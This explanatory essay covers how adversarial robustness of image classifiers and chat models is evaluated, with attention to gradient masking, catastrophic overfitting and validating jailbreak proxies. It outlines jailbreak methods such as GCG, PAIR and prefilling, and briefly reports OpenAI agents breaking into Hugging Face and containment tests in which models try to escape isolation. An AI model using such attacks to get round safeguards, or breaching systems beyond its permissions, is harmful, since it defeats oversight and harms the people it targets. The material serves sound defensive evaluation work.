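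Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- one-step attacks work better than many-step ones;
- black-box attacks work better than white-box ones;
- random guessing finds failures that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger limit on the change doesn't make attacks more successful;
- attacks fail on some images even with no limit at all.

The last sign is the easiest to interpret, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a classifier that kept 16% accuracy under such an attack. The signs help catch bad evaluations. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests for masking would have given strong evidence against a recent defence's original results.

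But a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, and object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A model can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. Wong and Rice trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several versions of FGSM and tested them with 50-step PGD at $\epsilon=8/255$.

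| One-step training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the image, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Accuracy on clean images does not reveal the problem, and accuracy under FGSM is misleading. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD collapsed from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A team that saved one checkpoint before the collapse and one after, then ranked them by FGSM accuracy, would have kept the later one, which had no resistance to PGD.

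FGSM finds the most damaging change only if the gradient is the same everywhere within the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\;\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big].$$

This *gradient alignment* is 1 if the loss is linear around the image and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply at the collapse. Training optimizes the network to resist the one change that FGSM produces, and the network can do this by making the loss nonlinear around the image so that FGSM produces a harmless change.

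Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start helped because it made the average change smaller. This is a simpler reason than Wong and Rice's, who thought it helped by making the training attacks more varied. With a step of 7/255 and no randomness, one-step training reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The random start worked for limits up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

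Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *SORA* (2026) groups them by approach, including random noise, extra terms in the training objective and step sizes that adapt during training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports an early warning sign, which is that a few of the one-step attacks already lower the loss instead of raising it before the collapse.

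Pan's 2026 preprint, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in much finer detail. Within 100 batches of training images, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Under three-step PGD, robust accuracy appeared to rise, to 86%. Wong and Rice had recommended a quick check after each epoch with five-step PGD on a single batch, and it caught the collapse in their runs. Pan's result suggests that a check with fewer steps can miss it.

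Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the network's weights and restores that average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops on held-out images. Combined with a one-step training method designed for it, the remedy prevented the collapse in every run, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the remedy collapsed. It did not prevent the collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

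### Refusals learned for plain requests

Chat models may fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of plainly worded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The model can do well on these examples by learning to recognise how such requests are usually worded. If the proxy also uses plainly worded requests, the model will comply with close to 0% of them, whether or not it would refuse the same requests if they were disguised.

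A cheap test can overstate robustness by a wide margin. In the study by Park and colleagues, models that refused every plain request often complied with jailbreaks. The study didn't examine how the models had learned to refuse, so it doesn't prove that narrow training caused the difference.

Safety training doesn't always make the proxy unreliable. When Beyer and colleagues trained a model with circuit breakers, its scores on plain requests stayed roughly in line with the suite's results, perhaps because that method disrupts harmful answers as they begin instead of teaching the model to recognise certain wordings.

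### Choosing by a proxy and training against it

A team can use the same proxy to choose among finished models or as a target for training. Choosing mostly preserves the correlation between the proxy and the reference test, while training can destroy it. A small model of the proxy score shows why. Let

$$P=R+E,$$

where $R$ is real robustness and $E$ is everything else that raises the score, such as a masked gradient or a habit of refusing certain phrases.

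When a team chooses among finished models, its choice doesn't change their $R$ or $E$. If $R$ and $E$ vary independently and the correlation between $P$ and $R$ is $r$, then on average a share $r^2$ of the winner's lead in $P$ is a real lead in $R$. With a correlation of 0.9, that share is 81%, and the other 19% is the selection bias that the team can estimate in advance.

Training changes $R$ and $E$ instead of sampling them, and it changes most whatever is easiest to change. Suppose $R=a\,w_1$ and $E=b\,w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two adjustable weights. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ that raises $P$ adds $\eta a$ to the first weight and $\eta b$ to the second, so

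$$\Delta R=\eta a^2,\qquad \Delta E=\eta b^2.$$

If the score is three times as sensitive to the second weight ($b=3a$), only a tenth of the improvement is real. The old correlation of 0.9 does not rule this out, because $E$ may have varied very little among models not trained to raise $P$.

In a real network, $R$ can even fall while $P$ rises, as in catastrophic overfitting. Pan measured the training objective and the robustness at points between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones. The objective stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Because the objective hardly changed, minimizing it would do little to move the weights back.

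Mendes and colleagues used one-step training only to choose settings, which is safer. A misleading trial can still lead to poor settings, but the final model never trains on the one-step attack, so a collapse in the trial runs doesn't carry over to it.

Choosing models by a proxy score differs only in degree from training against it. A team that changes its training data every week and keeps whatever lowers the score is training against the proxy, only more slowly. Choosing among finished models also doesn't prevent the proxy from overstating robustness if all of them trained on the attack used for screening.

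Training on a weak attack can still work, however. Wong and Rice trained two small networks on handwritten digits and calculated the exact share of test images that each would label correctly under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). The share was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness from FGSM training, which takes less compute, was real. They could not have distinguished this result from a collapse if they had tested the networks only with FGSM.

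### Indicators of attack failure

An attack may fail because it is flawed, so testers need a way to check it. Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic checks for gradient-based attacks.

| Indicator | What has gone wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | approximate the part that causes this |
| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, after tiny random changes | average over many random changes |
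| Silent success | the attack found a change that works but returned a later one that doesn't | return the best change found |
| Incomplete optimization | the attack was still making progress in its last ten steps | take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | the attack fools a simplified stand-in but not the defended model | attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | use a different loss |

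Silent success is an ordinary programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, and it affected a third of the images in the original evaluation of one defence.

The indicators flagged the original evaluations of all seven defences that Pintor and colleagues re-tested. The original robust accuracies ranged from 32% to 95%, and none was above 9% after the repairs. The indicators flagged neither of the two sound evaluations, one of an undefended classifier and one of an adversarially trained one. These results are good evidence that the indicators catch known mistakes. But Pintor and colleagues had picked most of the seven defences because other researchers had already shown the evaluations to be wrong, and two sound evaluations are too few to estimate the indicators' false alarm rate.

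Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of APGD on six more published models reputed to be robust, and at least one indicator flagged each model. For every model, the attack failed on at least two of the ten images they checked, even with no limit on how much it could change the image. They call these evaluations unreliable, but they didn't go on to break the models. A flag is a reason to build a better attack, but the model may still be as robust as its developers reported.

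The absence of flags doesn't prove that a model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. A stronger attack may still succeed where one with no visible fault has failed.

### Planting a known weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, take a more direct approach. They put a weakness into the model on purpose and check whether the attack finds it. For each test image $x_c$, the procedure has four steps:

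1. Draw random altered images well inside the attacker's limit, and others exactly at the limit $\epsilon$.
2. Keep all layers of the original network, $f^*$, except the last.
3. Train a new last layer, $g$, to separate the two groups perfectly. If it can't, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier $h=g\circ f^*$, starting from $x_c$.

Every image drawn at the limit now gets a different label from $x_c$, so the tester knows that an adversarial example exists. If the attack doesn't find one, its failure against the original model is little evidence that the model is robust. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try random guessing on the same classifier, because the test doesn't show that an attack is effective if guessing does just as well.

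The test flagged 11 of 13 published defences whose original evaluations all turned out to be flawed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11. The other two had no successful attack on record, so they are the better evidence that the test can reveal something new.

For the first defence, the original attack scored only 0.04 on the test because of an error in the code that changed the model's behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence included a detector that rejects suspicious images, which the original attack ignored. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

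The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the model had given it rather than from the correct one. If the model had mislabeled an image, the attack could therefore correct the mistake. The test can't detect this error because the planted classifier always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, random guessing found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time, so even a poor attack could pass.

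If the planted weakness is made harder to find, however, a good attack may fail to find it. Four of the 13 improved attacks scored below 0.95, although each had broken its defence. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that even better attacks may exist in these cases. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random guessing does much worse.

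A perfect score is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the attack. The attack has found a weakness that the tester planted in a modified model, and the original model may have others that are harder to find. The test also needs a suitable last layer to replace, so developers of unusual defences have to write their own version of the test.

Neither method can detect a wrong threat model or a judge that misclassifies replies. Neither applies to a proxy that sends plain requests to a chat model, because that proxy doesn't search for anything. Even when the proxy's code is correct and every refusal is genuine, the model may still answer a reworded request.

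## Refining a result and testing it independently

A team can follow up a promising score by refining it or by testing it independently. *Refinement* repeats the same kind of test with more prompts, samples or attack steps. An *independent test* replaces the parts of the first test most likely to be wrong, such as its prompts, judge or attack method. Refinement is usually easier to arrange, but it repeats any systematic error in the first test.

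### A more precise wrong answer

Suppose attacks on a checkpoint really succeed on 10% of requests. The judge recognises 90% of the successes but also flags 5% of the failed attacks. On average, the team will measure a success rate of

$$0.9\times10\%+0.05\times90\%=13.5\%.$$

The table shows the 95% confidence interval around that result for tests of different sizes.

| Requests | Measured rate | 95% interval |
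|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.5% | 6.8% to 20.2% |
| 1,100 | 13.5% | 11.5% to 15.5% |
| 10,000 | 13.5% | 12.8% to 14.2% |

With 100 requests, the interval is wide, but it contains the true rate. A thousand more requests narrow it so much that the true rate falls outside, and the team becomes more confident in a wrong answer. If $b$ is the systematic error, $p$ the expected measured rate and $n$ the number of requests, the average squared error is

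$$b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

More requests reduce only the random error. Here the systematic error is 3.5 percentage points. The random error is about the same size with 100 requests but only 1 point with 1,100, so requests beyond that would hardly help.

A person reading the flagged replies could find the problem quickly. A third of them are false alarms, so a sample of 30 would contain about ten.

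Running an attack for more steps reduces one systematic error, because a longer search misses fewer weaknesses, but it still finds only those that this kind of attack can exploit. Suppose an attack that adds a string of characters succeeds on 30% of requests after 500 steps and levels off at 35% with more. If rewording the requests would succeed on 60%, running the first attack for longer would not reveal that.

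### What two tests can share

Two tests that agree are stronger evidence if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the proxy and the later test each pass 20% of weak models by mistake. If $q$ is that share and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two tests' mistakes, the share of weak models that pass both is

$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q).$$

This is 4% if the mistakes are unrelated, 12% if their correlation is 0.5, and 20% if they always coincide, in which case the later test adds nothing.

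| Shared part | What can go wrong in both tests | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | the model refuses familiar wordings and answers others | write new requests |
| Judge | the judge misreads the same style of reply | check the replies by hand |
| Attack family | the search can't find certain weaknesses | add an attack that works differently |
| Threat model | the team has overlooked a type of attacker | ask outsiders to review the threat model |
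| People | the same programmers repeat the same error | bring in other testers with their own code |
| Knowledge of earlier results | testers search less hard where they expect no failure | hide the earlier scores |

Errors in shared code can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is. In *Position*, Beyer and colleagues show that mishandling invisible space characters can cut the GCG attack's success rate by 28% on one model. They also found that widely used versions of the attack often fail to exclude special control symbols, so it can produce prompts that no user could enter. Running the same faulty code for longer will repeat the error.

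A second automatic judge may not be independent of the first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested each judge on the replies that all the other judges had misclassified. Three of the four judges classified 51% to 59% of all replies correctly, but only 17% to 30% of these difficult ones. Their accuracy would not have dropped like this if their mistakes were unrelated, so human labels are a better check than another model's agreement.

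The later test can confirm the earlier one only if both use the same threat model. If the proxy covers users with a chat window and the later test gives attackers the model's weights, the results can disagree and both be correct. The team should still ask someone outside it whether the shared threat model leaves anything out.

Testers who don't know the earlier scores can still know how the defence works. An adaptive attacker needs to know about the model's training and filters, but not which checkpoint the team prefers.

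### Shared parts in published proxy studies

The best evidence for proxies on chat models is Beyer and colleagues' comparison with a suite of six attacks. Its two stages had a good deal in common. Both used the same 300 requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Beyer and colleagues give only one rule for counting a success, that both the HarmBench judge and LlamaGuard 3 must flag the reply, so both stages apparently used the same judges.

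Some of the agreement between plain requests and the suite may therefore come from these shared instruments. This is an inference from the design, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that two models never give a harmful reply, but the judges wrongly flag one reply in a thousand from the first model and one in ten thousand from the second. If the errors are independent, the success rates on the suite, which has 727 prompts per request, would be about 52% and 7%. With enough plain requests, the proxy would rank the models in the same order, although neither had done anything harmful. Real judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for a harmful answer, and here two judges had to agree, so the real effect is probably much smaller. However, both judges are among the four that did badly in the human audit.

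The attacks are less independent of some proxies than of others. Prefilling starts the model's response with an agreeable opening, and GCG searches for a string that makes the model produce the same kind of opening itself. GCG and AmpleGCG, a model trained to write similar strings, supply 450 of the suite's 727 prompts. Plain requests have less in common with the attacks, so their high rank correlation is more impressive.

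Beyer and colleagues could check part of this without running new attacks. They could calculate the proxy scores from 150 of the requests and the suite's results from the other 150, then see how far the correlation falls. The smaller samples would cause some of the drop, so they should compare this drop with the one they get when both tests use the same 150 requests. They could also have people label some of the saved replies.

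Several other studies of language models are designed to predict the result of a longer version of the same test. A shortened benchmark is part of the full one, and a forecast that uses the first 100 tries to predict success after 1,000 has the same requests, attack and judge as the full test. These methods can save a lot of computation, but they don't test the result independently. The scores for untrained image classifiers share much less with their reference tests, because they are computed without an attack or a judge. Their correlations with those tests are lower, but less likely to result from shared methods.

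### Designing a confirming test

For a *confirming test*, the team decides in advance how it will test the chosen model and what it will do with the result. In the invented case of the team training a model to refuse help with fraud, a written plan might look like this:

1. The attacker sees only the chat window, knows the training method, and may send ten messages per request.
2. The metric is the share of requests for which the attacker gets usable instructions. To pass, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below 30%.
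3. The test uses 400 new requests by people who haven't seen the old ones.
4. People check a sample of the judge's decisions.
5. Experts have 40 hours to adapt their attacks to the model, using practice requests that are not among the 400.
6. The testers also attack three randomly chosen checkpoints that the proxy rejected, without knowing which they are.
7. The plan says what happens if the proxy and the confirming test disagree.

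The team has to set the metric and the pass mark first because it could otherwise pick whichever summary favours its preferred model. The pass mark should depend on the harm the team can accept rather than on the earlier 22%, because attackers who adapt will usually do better than a fixed suite.

A good model is more likely to pass when the test uses more requests. If its true rate under this test is 22%, it has about a 78% chance of passing with 200 requests and 96% with 400. A model with a true rate of exactly 30% has about a 3% chance of passing with 400. Many papers use much smaller tests. In *Position*, Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. They calculate that even with 150, an observed rate of 50% has a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%.

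Testing the winner on new requests also corrects for the luck in its old score. That score also overstates robustness if the old requests or similar ones have entered the training data. Beyer and colleagues criticise AdvBench for its repetitive structure, so a new test needs different wording as well as different topics. It should include other languages if the product's users speak them.

A judge's scores need particular care when the attack uses a judge to guide its search, because the attack can succeed by finding replies that the judge scores wrongly. The auditors tested a version of GCG that works this way. When it was used on Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance, compared with 64% for ordinary GCG.

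*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are actually harmful, as in the audit, one flagged reply is weak evidence that the attack worked. The chance that at least one is harmful rises to 71% with five flagged replies and 92% with ten, provided the judge's mistakes are independent. They often won't be, because a judge may make the same mistake on every reply to a request, so people should still read some of the replies.

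This test differs from another run of the suite mainly because the attackers can adapt. If they find nothing, the team should check that the attacks work, for instance by planting a weakness for them to find.

#### Testing rejected models

The plan includes three rejected checkpoints to find out whether the proxy rejected any wrongly. If the team picked the three that came closest to qualifying instead of a random sample, it couldn't estimate how often the proxy is wrong about the other rejected checkpoints.

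Three tests are likely to reveal a mistake only if it is frequent. If one of the 17 rejected checkpoints would have met the pass mark, a random sample of three has an 18% chance of including it. If five would have, the chance of including at least one is 68%. A team that screens regularly should pool these results across rounds. After ten rounds, each testing three rejected models and finding no wrong rejections, the true share of wrong rejections could still be nearly 10%, but the team would know much more than after one round. These estimates apply only while new candidates resemble the old ones.

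#### When the stages disagree

A successful attack that people have verified should count whichever test found it, even if the model passes a later one.

If a model passes the proxy but fails the confirming test, the team shouldn't release it and should reconsider the rejected candidates. If a model fails the proxy but passes the confirming test, the team should consider releasing it, and should compare the two tests again before using the proxy on models of that kind.

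An independent test that changes everything at once is good at revealing a problem but leaves several possible explanations. The team can then look for the cause by changing one part at a time. To test the judge, it can ask the people who checked the new replies to check the old ones too. It can also run the old attacks on the new requests, or the new attacks on the old requests.

The plan should also limit reruns. A team that reruns only failed tests will eventually get a pass by chance. If the team has a good reason to run a test again, it should combine both results.

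### Returning to the final test

A confirming test gradually becomes another screen if the team keeps reusing it. Suppose every version of a model has a true success rate of 30%, which gives each a 3% chance of passing the test. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 26% after ten versions and 46% after twenty. The team can therefore end up reporting a pass without having improved the model.

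Training on the failures makes the problem worse. Suppose attackers succeed on 88 of the 400 requests and the team trains the model to refuse those 88. The attack success rate on the same 400 may fall almost to zero, while on new requests it may still be close to 22%. The team should fix known weaknesses, but because those requests are now part of training, it needs new ones to find out whether the repair works more generally.

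A team can make it harder to train against the test by having a separate group keep the requests and report only whether a model passed. This also makes failures harder to repair. The twenty-version calculation still applies when the team sees only passes and failures, so the final report should include the number of versions tested.

In *Position*, Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset come with a small development set for daily work and a full set for the main claims. They also want fixed, separate sets for robustness training and evaluation, and new held-out requests at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They warn that researchers may come to accept development-set results as sufficient and stop running the full test.

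New requests may be easier or harder than the old ones, so scores from different quarters aren't directly comparable. Testing one unchanged model on both sets would show roughly how much the difficulty has changed.

### Making the strong test cheaper

A faster strong attack could make the proxy unnecessary, and researchers have made real progress towards one for image classifiers. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) begin by noting that AutoAttack needs about 115 and 177 hours on one older data-centre processor to evaluate the top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

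Ordinary PGD can get stuck at a change to the input that no small step within the attacker's limit improves, even though a better change exists elsewhere. CR Attack temporarily lets the search go beyond that limit, so it can find a more promising direction and then return.

With a limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel, the search works as follows:

1. It runs PGD and picks the wrong label that the classifier then finds most likely.
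2. It starts again from the original image and, for ten rounds, allows changes of up to 12 brightness steps.
3. It returns to the limit of 8, with one round at 4 to push the search away from its current position.
4. After 30 rounds it halves the step size and the extra allowance, so the next relaxed limits are 10, then 9, and so on, for 150 rounds in total.
5. It repeats this for other likely wrong labels.

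After each round, the program brings the changes in a copy of the image back within the original limit of 8 and checks whether this copy fools the classifier, so every success is a valid attack under the original threat model.

Pan and colleagues tested 105 published models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CR Attack found more failures than AutoAttack on 95 of them. On average, it needed about 1/38 as many forward passes (running the network to get an answer) as AutoAttack and 1/16 as many backward passes (computing a gradient).

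A faster attack can weaken the case for screening models with a proxy. If a team had twenty classifiers that each needed 177 hours of AutoAttack, testing them all would take 3,540 hours, and testing three finalists would take 531. If CR Attack's average saving on CIFAR-10 applied to these models, the team could test all twenty in under 200 hours. It would then have no proxy to validate and would not have to drop any candidate based on a prediction.

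An attack that uses less compute than the reference test also has an advantage over a proxy that merely correlates with robustness. Each successful attack is a real failure of the model, so if the attack finds more failures than the reference test, its result is closer to the truth. When a correlational proxy disagrees with the reference test, the disagreement is normally evidence against the proxy.

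CR Attack relies on gradients throughout, so gradient masking would probably defeat it. AutoAttack also includes the gradient-free Square attack. The comparison covers only small changes to each pixel. A sensible compromise is to run CR Attack on every candidate, then test the best one with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack. The team could count an image as a failure if any of the three attacks succeeds.

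Chat models have no equally convincing replacement for a slow suite. According to *Position*, GCG with default settings needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, needs up to about 60,000 forward passes plus the judge's computation. But PAIR tests for different weaknesses, so it isn't a faster version of GCG. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red may come closer to replacing a slow suite. Developers choosing a network design before training will still need a proxy, because they have no finished model to attack.

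### How OpenAI stages its tests

OpenAI's documents describe combining quick tests with thorough ones. The clearest description of this two-stage testing is in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but it covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than robustness.

OpenAI's *scalable evaluations* are automated tests that measure proxies for whether a model has reached a capability threshold. For each test, OpenAI sets an *indicative threshold* in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. *Deep dives* provide further evidence to validate those findings. They can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

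Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, then reviews the results. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under this version of the framework, OpenAI reports that the group found neither model had reached the "High" threshold in any category.

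The dangerous error is for a scalable evaluation to score a capable model too low. Deep dives triggered only by high scores would never reveal this error. OpenAI's framework also calls for periodic deep dives to validate the scalable evaluations, and these could catch the error if they include some low-scoring models.

OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because it wants to know what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. A low score means that the model can't do much harm in that area, even without refusals. The score doesn't measure how well the model's refusals would hold up, which is most of what a jailbreak test measures.

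Robustness comes up in the framework's later discussion of safeguards. There OpenAI lists possible evidence that users can't get around a model's refusals:

- public and private jailbreak benchmarks;
- automated and expert attacks, with the success achieved for a given amount of resources;
- rewards for members of the public who find jailbreaks;
- the number of jailbreaks found in earlier products.

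The list runs from tests that need few resources to tests that need many, but OpenAI offers it as a set of examples and doesn't prescribe an order. OpenAI promises a measure of effectiveness and a threshold for each safeguard, but the framework gives no benchmark score that would trigger or rule out an expert attack. The Safety Advisory Group can request more tests of the safeguards. OpenAI may also invite outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available.

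This version dates from April 2025 and still seems to be the latest one published. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way. (In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

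In November 2026, OpenAI said it tests both models and safeguards at each of three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release to the public. During research, teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact other agents they should be isolated from. These tests measure how robust the containment system is against an attacker that can adapt, but they don't measure whether a chat model resists a user's jailbreak.

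Outside assessment is the closest this process comes to an independent test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, or add evidence for them, and to protect against blind spots. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company has since reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as it should. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors may get access to checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data.

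That access should help them find errors that no outsider could detect from a finished product. It also means they may work with the developer's own data and test code, so they aren't fully independent. To find errors in those materials, they will sometimes need to write their own prompts and check the replies themselves. The announced work concerns alignment and monitoring more than resistance to jailbreaks.

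OpenAI has reported at least one conclusion drawn from early results. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company says that internal evaluations of its unreleased Astra model and expert assessments led it to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. But this conclusion again concerns what the model can do.

The published documents don't seem to show how an early robustness score affected a later decision. They don't link a checkpoint's jailbreak result to OpenAI's choice of which checkpoint to keep, drop, or have experts attack. OpenAI may keep such records internally. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the proxy tests screen candidates or only run alongside the thorough tests, and can't calculate how often a proxy test rejects a good model.

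A company could report this without publishing its attacks. A table with the number of candidates, their early scores, the decision about each and any later results would be enough. The reporting form in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* already covers how companies test whether a model is fit to move beyond development, so the table would fit naturally there.
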